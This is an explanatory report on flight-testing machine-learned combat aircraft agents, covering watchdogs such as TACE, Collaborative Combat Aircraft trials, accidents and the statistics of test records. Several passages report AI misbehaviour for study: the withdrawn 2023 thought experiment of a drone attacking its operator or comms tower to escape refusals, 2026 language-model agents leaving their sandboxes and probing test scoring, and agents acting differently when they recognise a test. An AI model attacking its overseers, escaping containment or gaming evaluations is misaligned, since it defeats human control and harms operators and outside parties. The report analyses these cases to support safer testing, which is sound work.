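The Edwards team ran ten exercises, covering lost links, excessive bank angles, boundary violations and aircraft that came too close to each other. SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018) reports that the first flight test there took three days and used a hand-launched Lynx. Lutz and colleagues, who include developers and users of TACE, call the tests a success but do not report how quickly the watchdog reacted or how far the drones went past a limit. The watchdog supervised software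 that stood in for a developer's agent, and their paper does not describe that software as machine-learned.

A fast jet needs much more room to turn than these drones. Banked at 60 degrees, a drone flying at 65 feet per second turns in a radius of about 75 feet, compared with more than a mile for the jet in the Guardrails example. A jet's watchdog can use the same logic, but it has to act much further from the boundary.

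The Navy's Atlantic Test Range in Maryland wanted only the geofencing part of TACE, to help drones cross safely between two areas of restricted airspace. It asked for a ground display to warn the operator, so that it didn't have to install another computer on the aircraft. This works only if the operator notices the warning and the radio link is working.

### The Osprey that was programmed to leave its airspace

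In July 2023, testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida tried TACE on the Osprey MK III, a small uncrewed aircraft. Some descriptions make this sound like a test of an agent's judgement. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, for example, says the aircraft had to choose between its orders and its rules, and that "its AI made the right decision."

According to the official account, King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, the testers deliberately programmed the onboard software to fly the Osprey out of its permitted airspace. Each time the aircraft was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog disconnected that software and sent the aircraft to a safe point. The software did not keep to the boundary on its own, and as far as the account shows, it would have flown the aircraft out if the watchdog had not stopped it.

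The experiment was a well-designed test of the watchdog because the Osprey's software, like the scripted controller planned for Have Leash, could produce the same violation on demand. The aircraft made five flights over three days, the first on 20 July, and flew for 2.7 hours in total. King does not give the number of attempts to cross the boundary or the distance at which the watchdog acted.

To test whether a trained agent respects a boundary by itself, testers could place a valuable target just outside the fence and run the agent in simulation with the watchdog off. If the agent stayed inside, they could move the target closer or make it more valuable. The Osprey flights provide no evidence about how a trained agent would behave in that situation.

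Eglin aimed to make small drones safe enough to test near other aircraft, and the Osprey flew near the base while ordinary crewed flights continued at the airfield. The testers used a light aircraft partly for this reason. The Osprey weighs 50 pounds (King, 2025, *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*). A crash could still kill someone, but it would be much less destructive than a jet crash.

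### Machine-learned agents on the XQ-58A

Five days after the first Osprey flight, trained agents flew a much larger uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-58A Valkyrie jet, on the same range. They flew it for three hours on 25 July 2023, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). The laboratory calls this the first time its machine-learned algorithms flew this type of aircraft. A photograph shows a crewed F-15E flying in formation with the Valkyrie.

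In preparation, the algorithms went through nearly all the stages described earlier: millions of hours of simulation, ten flights on the X-62A, hardware-in-the-loop tests for the XQ-58A, and ground tests. This is a rare public example of one team's agents moving from a crewed test aircraft to an uncrewed one. The laboratory does not say whether the same trained policy flew both aircraft or how much retraining was needed.

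Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". In its account, the laboratory did not name the layers or say whether any had to intervene. If none did, the flight showed that they could run alongside an agent that was working properly without interfering with it. That is useful, but the Osprey test is better evidence that a safeguard works, because the testers forced one to intervene.

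During the flight, the agents also solved a tactical "challenge problem" that the laboratory does not describe. Hamilton said that skills developed in this way would be "immediately transferrable" to other programmes. *BVR Sim* got uneven results when it moved one policy between aircraft types, which is a good reason to test Hamilton's claim separately on each aircraft.

### What has flown on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

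The Air Force's programme has two prototypes in flight testing, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A. Both received approval for production in June 2026. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the mission software, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue, a possible future competitor, had also flown by early October, according to Rogoway's *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (2026).

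| Reported in 2026 | Aircraft | Mission software | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | YFQ-42A | Sidekick (Collins) | Follow a ground operator's orders for over four hours |
| February | YFQ-44A | Hivemind (Shield AI) | Respond to changes of plan during a mission |
| July | YFQ-44A | Lattice (Anduril) | Fire an inert missile at a simulated target |
| October | YFQ-44A | Hivemind | Carry out an F-22 pilot's orders |
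| November | Not disclosed | Hivemind | Fly as a group and practise long-range tactics |

The Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous. On the YFQ-42A flight, an operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and then sent mission-level commands, according to Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Such a command might be to patrol an area, leaving the software to plan the turns. General Atomics said the aircraft followed its commands accurately, as Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) reports. This shows that the software and the aircraft can work together, but it is little evidence of whether the software makes good decisions in a fight.

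Taylor (2026) reports in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* that Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A was a similar integration test, with mid-mission updates and some initial behaviours. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes another flight that used both Hivemind and Lattice, which come from different companies. The aircraft completed tests with one, switched to the other and then landed. Changing software in the air could also be useful as a safeguard, provided that the aircraft stays under control during the change.

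ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an October test in which a pilot flying an F-22 sent broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot had to direct the uncrewed jet while flying another aircraft, a difficulty that a test from a ground console would not cover. The pilot can cancel an order but can't watch the uncrewed jet as closely as a safety pilot watches an agent.

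Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports the company's claim that Hivemind carried out those orders and, within three weeks, also flew several aircraft in formation using tactics for combat beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, describes the group flight as the programme's first. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that it took place on 26 October and that Shield AI did not disclose the number or type of aircraft. Without knowing how many aircraft flew and how far apart they were, it is hard to tell how demanding the formation was. DARPA had not announced group flights with its crewed F-16s by early October, so the uncrewed programme may have reached this stage first.

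It is also unclear how much of this software's behaviour was learned. Shield AI trained agents for the X-62A, but these accounts of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft refer to "mission autonomy" without specifying which behaviours came from machine learning and which from hand-written rules. A successful Hivemind flight is therefore not necessarily evidence of how well a neural network performs.

### Firing a missile at a simulated target

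The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes how the service prepared in stages for its first missile shot. The YFQ-44A first carried an inert missile to check that the aircraft still handled well. Testers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands correctly in a simulated environment.

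In July 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet took off from Edwards Air Force Base, and Anduril's Lattice software received the position and movement of a simulated target. An operator ordered an attack, and the jet fired an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". The missile could have followed position data sent to it, but its own radar had no real aircraft to detect. The test therefore covered the order, the launch and the flow of data, but not the missile's final search for its target. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reports a launch from the other prototype, whose missile also has to drop cleanly from an enclosed bay.

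In its July announcement, the Air Force says that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. General Dale White says in the same announcement that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person approves the attack and the software handles the steps that follow. How long the approval lasts then matters a lot. For example, an operator might approve a shot when the jet still needs 40 seconds to reach a firing position. If a friendly aircraft flies into the area after 30 seconds, somebody has to cancel the approval, or the software has to recognise that the situation has changed. An approval that expired after 20 seconds would force the operator to look again, but the shot would then fail if the link dropped. The Air Force does not state in the announcement which rule it uses.

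### What the operating unit is meant to find out

Engineers test whether an uncrewed aircraft works as its designers intended, while the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada has to find out whether ordinary airmen can prepare it, direct it and use it effectively in combat.

In April 2026, members of the U.S. Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A daily at Edwards. They did the checks before and after each flight, loaded weapons and directed the jet while it taxied and flew, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). Anduril's staff had previously led this work and handed it over entirely, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. Someone who has only the manual is more likely to reveal a confusing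 warning than an engineer who built the system and may get past it without thinking.

The base's test wing still worked beside the unit, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said his airmen were learning "at a speed and risk tolerance accepted by the USAF's most senior leaders". He acknowledged that early trials involve accepting more risk, though the accounts of the exercise don't specify which risks.

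In July the unit moved to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada. Its members serviced and refuelled the aircraft, loaded inert missiles and launched the aircraft again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). They also assessed how much equipment and support the aircraft would need at a remote base. That report mentions only the YFQ-44A, but a photograph in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) shows a YFQ-42A also landing there.

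Small differences in how quickly ground crews relaunch a jet can change how many aircraft the Air Force needs. If a jet flies two-hour missions and a crew can relaunch it in one hour, the jet completes four missions in a 12-hour day. If the crew needs two hours, the jet completes three. The Air Force would then need a third more aircraft to fly the same number of missions, even if the agents performed perfectly.

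The Air Force's operational test centre observed the Creech exercise under a new, faster process. Its commander said data from such exercises could inform decisions about fielding the aircraft well ahead of the usual schedule, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Data from an exercise will be more realistic than from a controlled test, but harder to interpret. If a mission fails, the cause might be the agent, the radio, the maintainers or the instructions they received, and the unit may not have time to repeat the mission with only one of these changed.

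In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. In *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) consider the journey itself significant because US aviation rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly. They infer that the Air Force needed special clearances and sent crewed chase aircraft.

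Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had described the exercise in September as the first time these aircraft would join older and newer crewed fighters in a combined attack. He wanted to learn whether pilots would come to trust the aircraft, and whether the radio and the button for choosing a target worked. The radio and button matter because even an agent that wins every simulated fight is no use to a pilot if it doesn't receive the pilot's orders.

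### Safeguards in Australia and Sweden

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, has gone further than the American prototypes in weapons testing. In December 2025, the Royal Australian Air Force used one to hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120 missile, according to Breaking Defense. The missile had to find and reach a real object, which was safe to test because the target was also uncrewed.

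The MQ-28 then joined crewed aircraft from several forces in Valiant Shield, a Pacific exercise held from 22 June to 1 July 2026. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports that, according to Boeing, the exercise gave the Experimental Operations Unit information on deploying and maintaining such aircraft. The company also says the aircraft has proved "combat capable", but the missile shot supports that only for the kind of target and conditions tested.

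During the Gripen E flights in May 2025, Saab and Helsing relied on the test pilot aboard, who could see other traffic and take over from the agent. Outside a test range, an uncrewed aircraft needs reserved airspace, special clearances or a chase aircraft for similar protection. Having a pilot aboard gives testers more freedom over where to fly, but the agent's mistakes can kill the pilot.

### Real aircraft, simulated enemies

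Testers can try harder turns and closer passes when nobody is aboard, as long as the other aircraft is also uncrewed or simulated. But a crash is still expensive and can stop testing. Breaking Defense reports that, according to an official, the new jets cost a third as much as an F-35A, which would be about $28 million each. Testing stopped for about a month after General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A in a crash in spring 2026.

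Much of the fighting remains simulated. In a US Navy test in December 2025, Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones. The drones and communications were real, but the two enemy aircraft and the F/A-18 leading the drones existed only in software. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the drones defended their patrol areas when the simulated enemies approached. The combat scenarios at Creech were also simulated.

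None of the accounts of the 2026 flights describes an attempt to jam the link between an uncrewed jet and its operator. On a test range, an aircraft that loses its link should stop what it is doing and fly somewhere safe. In combat, that behaviour would let an enemy defeat the aircraft with a radio jammer, but if the aircraft carried on with its mission, it would be acting without the human control that the Air Force promises "at all times". The Air Force may therefore have to change the lost-link behaviour that is safest in testing before the aircraft goes to war, and the test flights would then provide little evidence about the replacement.

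## Accidents, containment failures and the 2023 rogue-drone story

In May 2023, two months before trained agents flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a drone that attacked its operator. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary of his talk that described the attack as the result of a simulated test. No such test took place, but the reward problem in the story is real.

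### What Hamilton said, and what he took back

Willison (2023), a software developer, copied the Society's original wording onto his website on 1 June. In that version, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each attack. Training had reinforced the drone for destroying the sites, and it attacked the operator because the operator's refusals got in the way. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* quotes the second half of the story, in which the drone destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

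The Air Force denied the story the next day. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). She thought that others had probably taken Hamilton's comments out of context. In the Society's correction, however, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" in the talk, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Gizmodo Australia quotes a longer version of the correction, in which the thought experiment came from outside the military and Hamilton still calls the attack "a plausible outcome".

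There is no good reason to count the story as a test result, even though the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying it and outsiders can't inspect the service's simulations. The man who told the story withdrew it, and the passage that Willison copied names no simulator, developer or number of runs.

### The reward problem in the story

Misspecified rewards can produce this kind of behaviour in a simulator. In a hypothetical example, a drone faces ten missile sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. The drone may attack any site unless it receives a refusal. The table shows its total score under different reward rules.

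| What the drone does | 10 points per site | The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 10 points per approved site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks every site | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, then attacks every site | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The 50-point penalty protects the operator but not the tower, because the drone still gains just as much by silencing the operator another way. Awarding points only for approved sites removes that incentive. Even then, a drone could collect seven approvals, destroy the tower and attack the other three sites, and it would score the same 70 points as an obedient one. The developer therefore also needs a penalty for every unapproved attack. A safer design uses separate software to keep the weapon locked until an approval arrives, so that safety doesn't depend on the reward.

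For a drone to learn to attack its operator or tower, the simulation must contain an operator and a tower that it can hit, and hitting them must stop the refusals. The AlphaDogfight simulator contained two aircraft and no operator. The drone could learn the attack by trial and error, because in some training runs it would hit the operator by accident and score more. It would not need to work out that the operator was an obstacle, although the Society's wording suggests that it did. Learning this way would take many runs, so testers would have many chances to notice the behavior before any aircraft flew. The thought experiment is a good reason to check what an agent gains when its operator goes silent, but it doesn't show how often a real agent would learn to exploit this.

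### Accidents of uncrewed aircraft, 2025 to 2026

The real accidents are less dramatic, and most of them have no published official cause.

| Event | Published explanation | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost X helicopter crash, January 2025 | None found | Unknown |
| V-BAT near-collision with a crewed aircraft, July 2025 | The drone did not detect the other aircraft, according to unnamed sources | Detection system; hardware or software unknown |
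| Two Altius crashes, November 2025 | None found | Unknown |
| More than 50 V-BAT crashes, about 18 months to June 2026 | None found for the series | Unknown |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | The autopilot miscalculated weight and centre of gravity | Flight software |
| V-BAT propeller injury, May 2026 | The maker blames a breach of procedure; Romania was still investigating | Possibly people |

The YFQ-42A is the only Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype known to have crashed. It took off from General Atomics' airfield near Palmdale, California, at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026 and came down soon afterwards, according to Interia GeekWeek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie*. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight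 and centre of gravity. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident jointly, and flights had resumed by 21 May with corrected software.

A mistake of this kind can make an aircraft hard to control because the centre of gravity determines how strongly the aircraft reacts to its controls. An aircraft is stable in pitch only if its centre of gravity lies ahead of a point called the neutral point. If the autopilot assumes the two are 12 inches apart and the real distance is 6, a steady movement of the tail surface changes the wing's angle to the airflow by about twice as much as the autopilot expects. General Atomics does not give the size or direction of the error or explain what caused it.

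Any learned software aboard was probably not at fault. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. The autopilot is part of the flight software, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* does not report whether the separate mission software was running. None of these accounts describes the autopilot as machine-learned.

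The crash is still important for testing agents, because a watchdog such as TACE relies on the autopilot once it has cut off the agent. If the autopilot has the wrong figure for the aircraft's weight, it may also fly the escape maneuver badly. Bench tests could easily miss this, because a simulator that took its weight figures from the same file as the autopilot would contain the same error. Testers therefore need to weigh the aircraft and compare the result with the file.

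Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, told reporters that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (Breaking Defense, *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). Losing an empty prototype near the maker's airfield is better than losing one in combat. But Helfrich attributes the crash to pushing the envelope, and a wrong weight shortly after take-off doesn't sound like an error that only a crash could reveal. The Air Force could settle whether the crash was necessary by publishing why earlier tests missed the error.

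### Crashes without a published cause

Two Altius drones, winged aircraft made by Anduril, crashed in separate tests at Eglin Air Force Base in November 2025. One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after a military plane released it, and the other spiralled down soon afterwards, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which reproduces the beginning of a Reuters investigation based on an Air Force test summary. Mid Bay News reports that Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed the tests took place. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that a Ghost X, Anduril's uncrewed helicopter, fell out of control during US Army training in Germany in January 2025.

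A nosedive could come from a jammed control surface, a bad sensor or faulty software, and these accounts don't identify the cause. The OECD's monitor, which sorts news articles about AI failures, still classified the reports as AI events. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) labels one article an "incident", citing a direct link between an AI malfunction and harm, and another a "hazard". The second entry treats AI involvement as clear simply because the drones can operate with some autonomy. Counting such entries as AI failures means counting crashes whose cause nobody has published. The Anduril setbacks covered in the news also included engine damage from a nail, which The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* mentions while defending the company.

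The longest series of crashes involves the V-BAT, a vertical-takeoff drone made by Shield AI, which also developed agents for the X-62A. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that crashes destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on that figure, but says its customers have had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and the V-BAT has flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

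If the company's own fleet had flown all 18,000 hours in those 18 months, it would have lost one aircraft for every 360 hours of flight. It must have flown fewer hours, so the true loss rate was higher if both figures are right. That rate is poor for an aircraft that costs about $1 million, but it does not measure how well Shield AI's combat agents perform, since Reuters does not attribute the crashes to learned software. The crashes are a more direct concern for the company's planned jet, the X-BAT, because it is expected to use the V-BAT's flight controls.

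The near-collision happened in a test of the V-BAT's ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees flew near the drone in a Cessna with one employee's young son aboard. According to Reuters' sources, they realised that the drone had not detected them and steered out of the way. The test relied on the people in the Cessna to prevent a collision if the drone failed to detect them. Testers can keep the two aircraft at different heights so that a missed detection harms nobody.

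No published account attributes any of these accidents to a trained combat policy. This is only weak evidence that the policies are safe, because few causes are public and such policies have flown few hours. An accident with experimental control software aboard can also begin with a fault elsewhere, as the X-15 accident began with an electrical fault.

### When general-purpose agents got out

In 2026, some general-purpose AI agents left their sandboxes. These agents were built on language models and could write programs and use computers, but they were not flying aircraft. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe how OpenAI's agents reached the real systems of the company Hugging Face during a test in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had reached the systems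 of three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

A frozen flight policy could not have done this. It can only turn flight data into flight commands, and no amount of flying skill lets it open a network connection. The damage it can do is physical and depends on where the aircraft is, so a monitor can watch for it with a short list of measurements, which isn't possible for an agent with access to a computer and a network.

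The lesson about boundaries does carry over, because people can also set up a geofence incorrectly. If someone types a corner of the permitted area as 35.41 degrees north instead of 35.14, the corner moves by about 16 nautical miles. Even a monitor proven correct would then enforce the wrong boundary, and an agent that never approached the boundary would not reveal the mistake. Testers have to deliberately send something across the boundary, as they did with the Osprey, and compare where the monitor acts with an independently checked map.

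The comparison is closer when a general-purpose model works on an aircraft programme. A language model that explains an agent's flights, like the one Lieutenant Colonel Jensen wants, and a coding agent that revises flight software may both have access to files and networks. These tools need the kind of sandbox that failed in 2026, even if the policy they help produce can only move a control stick.

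### Could an agent behave differently because it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by having language models classify transcripts as coming from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. To show that a model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers have to add or remove the clues and see whether its behaviour changes. But METR judged that the actions of OpenAI's agents in July seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked, so agents can at least act on the fact that they are in a test.

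Language models are trained on text that includes many discussions of AI testing, while a flight policy receives only numbers about aircraft. If the policy has no memory, the same numbers always produce the same action, or the same probability of each action, so it can behave differently in war than in testing only if the numbers differ.

A policy's inputs often include something specific to its training setup. Suppose a policy receives its latitude and longitude, and every training flight takes place on one range with the boundary to the east. The policy may learn to turn west when under pressure because it lost points when it turned east. It can learn this habit without any concept of a range. Over another country, it might still turn west, even if that meant hitting a mountain or flying into an enemy. The elapsed-time input that upset the interception drone was a similar fault.

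Engineers can look for such habits by moving the whole simulated scene 200 miles, including the boundary and the opponent, and checking that the policy's actions stay the same. If the actions change, engineers can remove the coordinates and give the policy only distances to the things that matter.

A harder case arises when developers reward different behaviour in different conditions. They might penalise an agent for passing within 1,000 feet of a real aircraft but let it fly closer to simulated ones, with an input indicating which kind it faces. The agent would then be careful only when that input was set to "real". To an observer, it would seem to behave well when people could get hurt and recklessly otherwise. The developers rewarded this behaviour, but a single wrong setting could send the agent within 500 feet of a human pilot. Testers can check for this in simulation by reversing the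 input.

### What incident records miss

The Cessna near-collision became public about eleven months later, and only because two people told Reuters. It caused no damage and does not appear in accident records, although it reveals more about the V-BAT's detection system than many of the crashes do.

The records that do exist may be unreliable. Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports to make the V-BAT look better. He also alleges that it told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Shield AI says his claims lack merit, and Reuters does not report any ruling on them. The public can't check either account of the mishap reports because they are internal.

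Secrecy hides other events. The results of the 2023 dogfights are classified, and a crash in a secret programme might never appear in a public list. A legitimate reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of how an agent failed could help an enemy make it fail again. But secrecy also keeps other developers from learning about the fault.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide more information if somebody records them. If an agent flies too close to another aircraft 50 times and a monitor or pilot prevents a collision in 49 of them, an accident list contains one entry. The other 49 show how much the agent depends on intervention. With uncrewed jets, there may be nobody nearby to notice a close pass. Engineers then have to search the flight data for it, which requires setting a minimum safe distance before the flight.

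## How much the test results prove: statistics and outside reviews

The published flight campaigns report very few failures. The Guardrails team, for example, flew its safety monitor on the X-62A and counted successes at all 14 test points. A clean record like this is evidence that a system works, but after so few tests, the true failure rate could still be higher than most people would expect.

Suppose that every test point has the same chance *p* of failing and that no result affects another. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 10%, 14 straight successes would still happen about 23% of the time, so the Guardrails record can't exclude that rate. Statisticians usually draw the line where luck would produce the record only 5% of the time, which gives a 95% upper bound of

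*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 14 successes, the bound is about 19%. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Record, if nothing went wrong | Trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails test points | 14 | 19% |
| X-62A agent flights, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 | 13% |
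| Have Remy test points | 100 | 3% |
| Repeat runs of one VENOM scenario in simulation | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Only the first row is a published result, with the small overshoots in load factor counted as successes. Each of the other rows shows the most that a test record of its size could prove.

The same reasoning applies to hours of flight. If failures happen at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of getting through *T* hours without one is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. Ten test aircraft that each flew 300 hours a year would need a thousand years. The XQ-58A's three-hour flight in July 2023 could rule out only rates above one failure an hour. If one failure occurred during testing, the testers would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support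 the same claim.

### Why the arithmetic is generous

The formula assumes that trials are random draws from all the situations the aircraft will meet. But testers choose their test points, usually starting with easy ones, and leave out whatever the test range or safety rules don't allow, so a bound based on those points applies only to further flights of the same kind.

Chosen tests can also be harder than ordinary flying. The Guardrails pilot spent much of his time trying to push through the limits, so in routine use the monitor might fail much less often than 19% of the time. The team also had evidence from a proof and earlier drone flights, which the formula doesn't include. But no one can convert 14 chosen test points into a failure rate for combat.

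The test points weren't independent either. The team flew all 14 in five flights, in the same aircraft over the same range, within twelve days. If someone had loaded a boundary incorrectly before one flight, all the boundary tests in that flight would probably have failed together. In the extreme case, all the test points in a flight pass or fail together, so the team has five trials instead of 14 and the bound rises to 45%.

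The dogfighting agents came from four suppliers, and Aerospace America reports that DARPA swapped in different versions throughout the flights. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly, an equal split would give each supplier only about five, so the upper bound on each supplier's failure rate would again be 45%. Because agents were also retrained overnight, there is even less evidence about any one version.

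The test pilot Bill Gray told The Air Current that the X-62A flights were "low risk", but in the same interview he called the agents "completely unproven robots". Both can be true, because a good sandbox makes it safe to fly an agent that may perform badly.

### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

All these calculations assume that an agent's failure rate is stable enough to measure. James Valpiani told Prince that a learned algorithm asked to do the same thing twice might produce "two completely different outcomes". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested, likewise lists "non-deterministic" behaviour among the main differences between AI and other systems.

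For a frozen policy this needs some qualification, because such a policy is fixed arithmetic and doesn't change its answers by itself.

Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. Many learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation, train a policy that gives an average action and a spread. They then pick an action at random around the average so that the agent tries new things. With an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, about a third of the commands fall outside the range from 0.08 to 0.12. Developers can turn off the randomness after training and always use the average.

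Timing can also change a policy's output from one run to the next. If a busy computer delivers an observation 20 milliseconds late, two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour are 35 feet nearer to each other than they were on the previous run, so the policy receives different numbers and produces a different output.

Small differences in input can have large effects. Suppose an agent in a head-on pass turns left if the opponent is slightly left of its nose, and right otherwise. A sensor error of a tenth of a degree can then decide the course of the whole fight. A pilot who watched two apparently identical passes would say the agent had done two completely different things, and Valpiani's description would be fair, even though the policy had followed the same rule both times. Rounding differences between processors changed some of Lockheed Martin's simulated fights in the same way.

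The National Academies also say that a system may be unpredictable because it keeps learning after it enters service, which a frozen policy does not do.

Engineers can separate most of these causes by feeding a flight's recorded observations back into the agent on the ground. If the commands match the recording, the computation is repeatable and any difference between two flights came from the inputs. If they don't match, engineers should look for random sampling or a difference in hardware. They can then vary each input within its sensor's normal error and run the scenario 1,000 times in the simulator to see whether the results stay close together or split into two groups. Repeated real flights from the same starting point include gusts and other effects that the simulator may lack.

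An agent can behave the same way in every run and still be unsafe, as when a policy always hits the ground after a certain dive. Even a thousand successful runs of one dive give little evidence about how the agent would handle a dive ten degrees steeper.

### What the tests leave out, and what an enemy would change

Coverage is the share of possible situations that the tests include. If a fight depends on ten things, such as height, fuel and distance, and each has only five settings, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Tests can miss even ordinary ones. For example, testers might fly an agent with a missile under each wing, and again with none. If the agent fires one missile in combat, it then has to fly a jet that is heavier on one side, which it never did in testing.

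Even tests that cover all situations may include them in the wrong proportions. Researchers call this distribution shift. Suppose an agent loses 1% of its fights when its radar works normally and 20% when the enemy jams it. The agent loses 2.9% of its test fights if one in ten includes jamming, but it would lose 12.4% of real fights if the enemy jammed in six out of ten. Testers who record the two rates separately can calculate the overall loss rate for any mix of jammed and normal fights, but not for a kind of jamming they never tried.

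An enemy can also study the agent. Suppose an agent turns away whenever a radar locks onto it, which defeats most missile shots. An enemy who notices this can repeatedly lock on from 40 miles away without firing, until the agent runs low on fuel and goes home. If only one tactic in a hundred works against the agent, its average record looks excellent, but that average is a poor guide to how the agent will perform once an enemy finds that tactic and uses it every time.

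Testers can look for such a tactic by freezing the agent and training a second one whose only reward is for beating it. In league training, by contrast, the agent keeps changing in response to its opponents. If the second agent starts to win, engineers have found a weakness. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the agent is hard to beat, but a person or a better-trained opponent might still succeed.

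### Getting more from a few flights

Most randomly simulated fights go well. A failure search looks for those that don't by using each result to choose the next run. Suppose engineers are worried about collisions, and the closest pass in the first 100 simulated fights is 900 feet. The search program takes that fight, slightly changes the opponent's speed, height and timing, and keeps the changes that bring the jets closer. After a few hundred runs, it may reach a collision that random testing would produce once in 100,000 fights. The engineers can then replay the exact sequence and retrain the agent.

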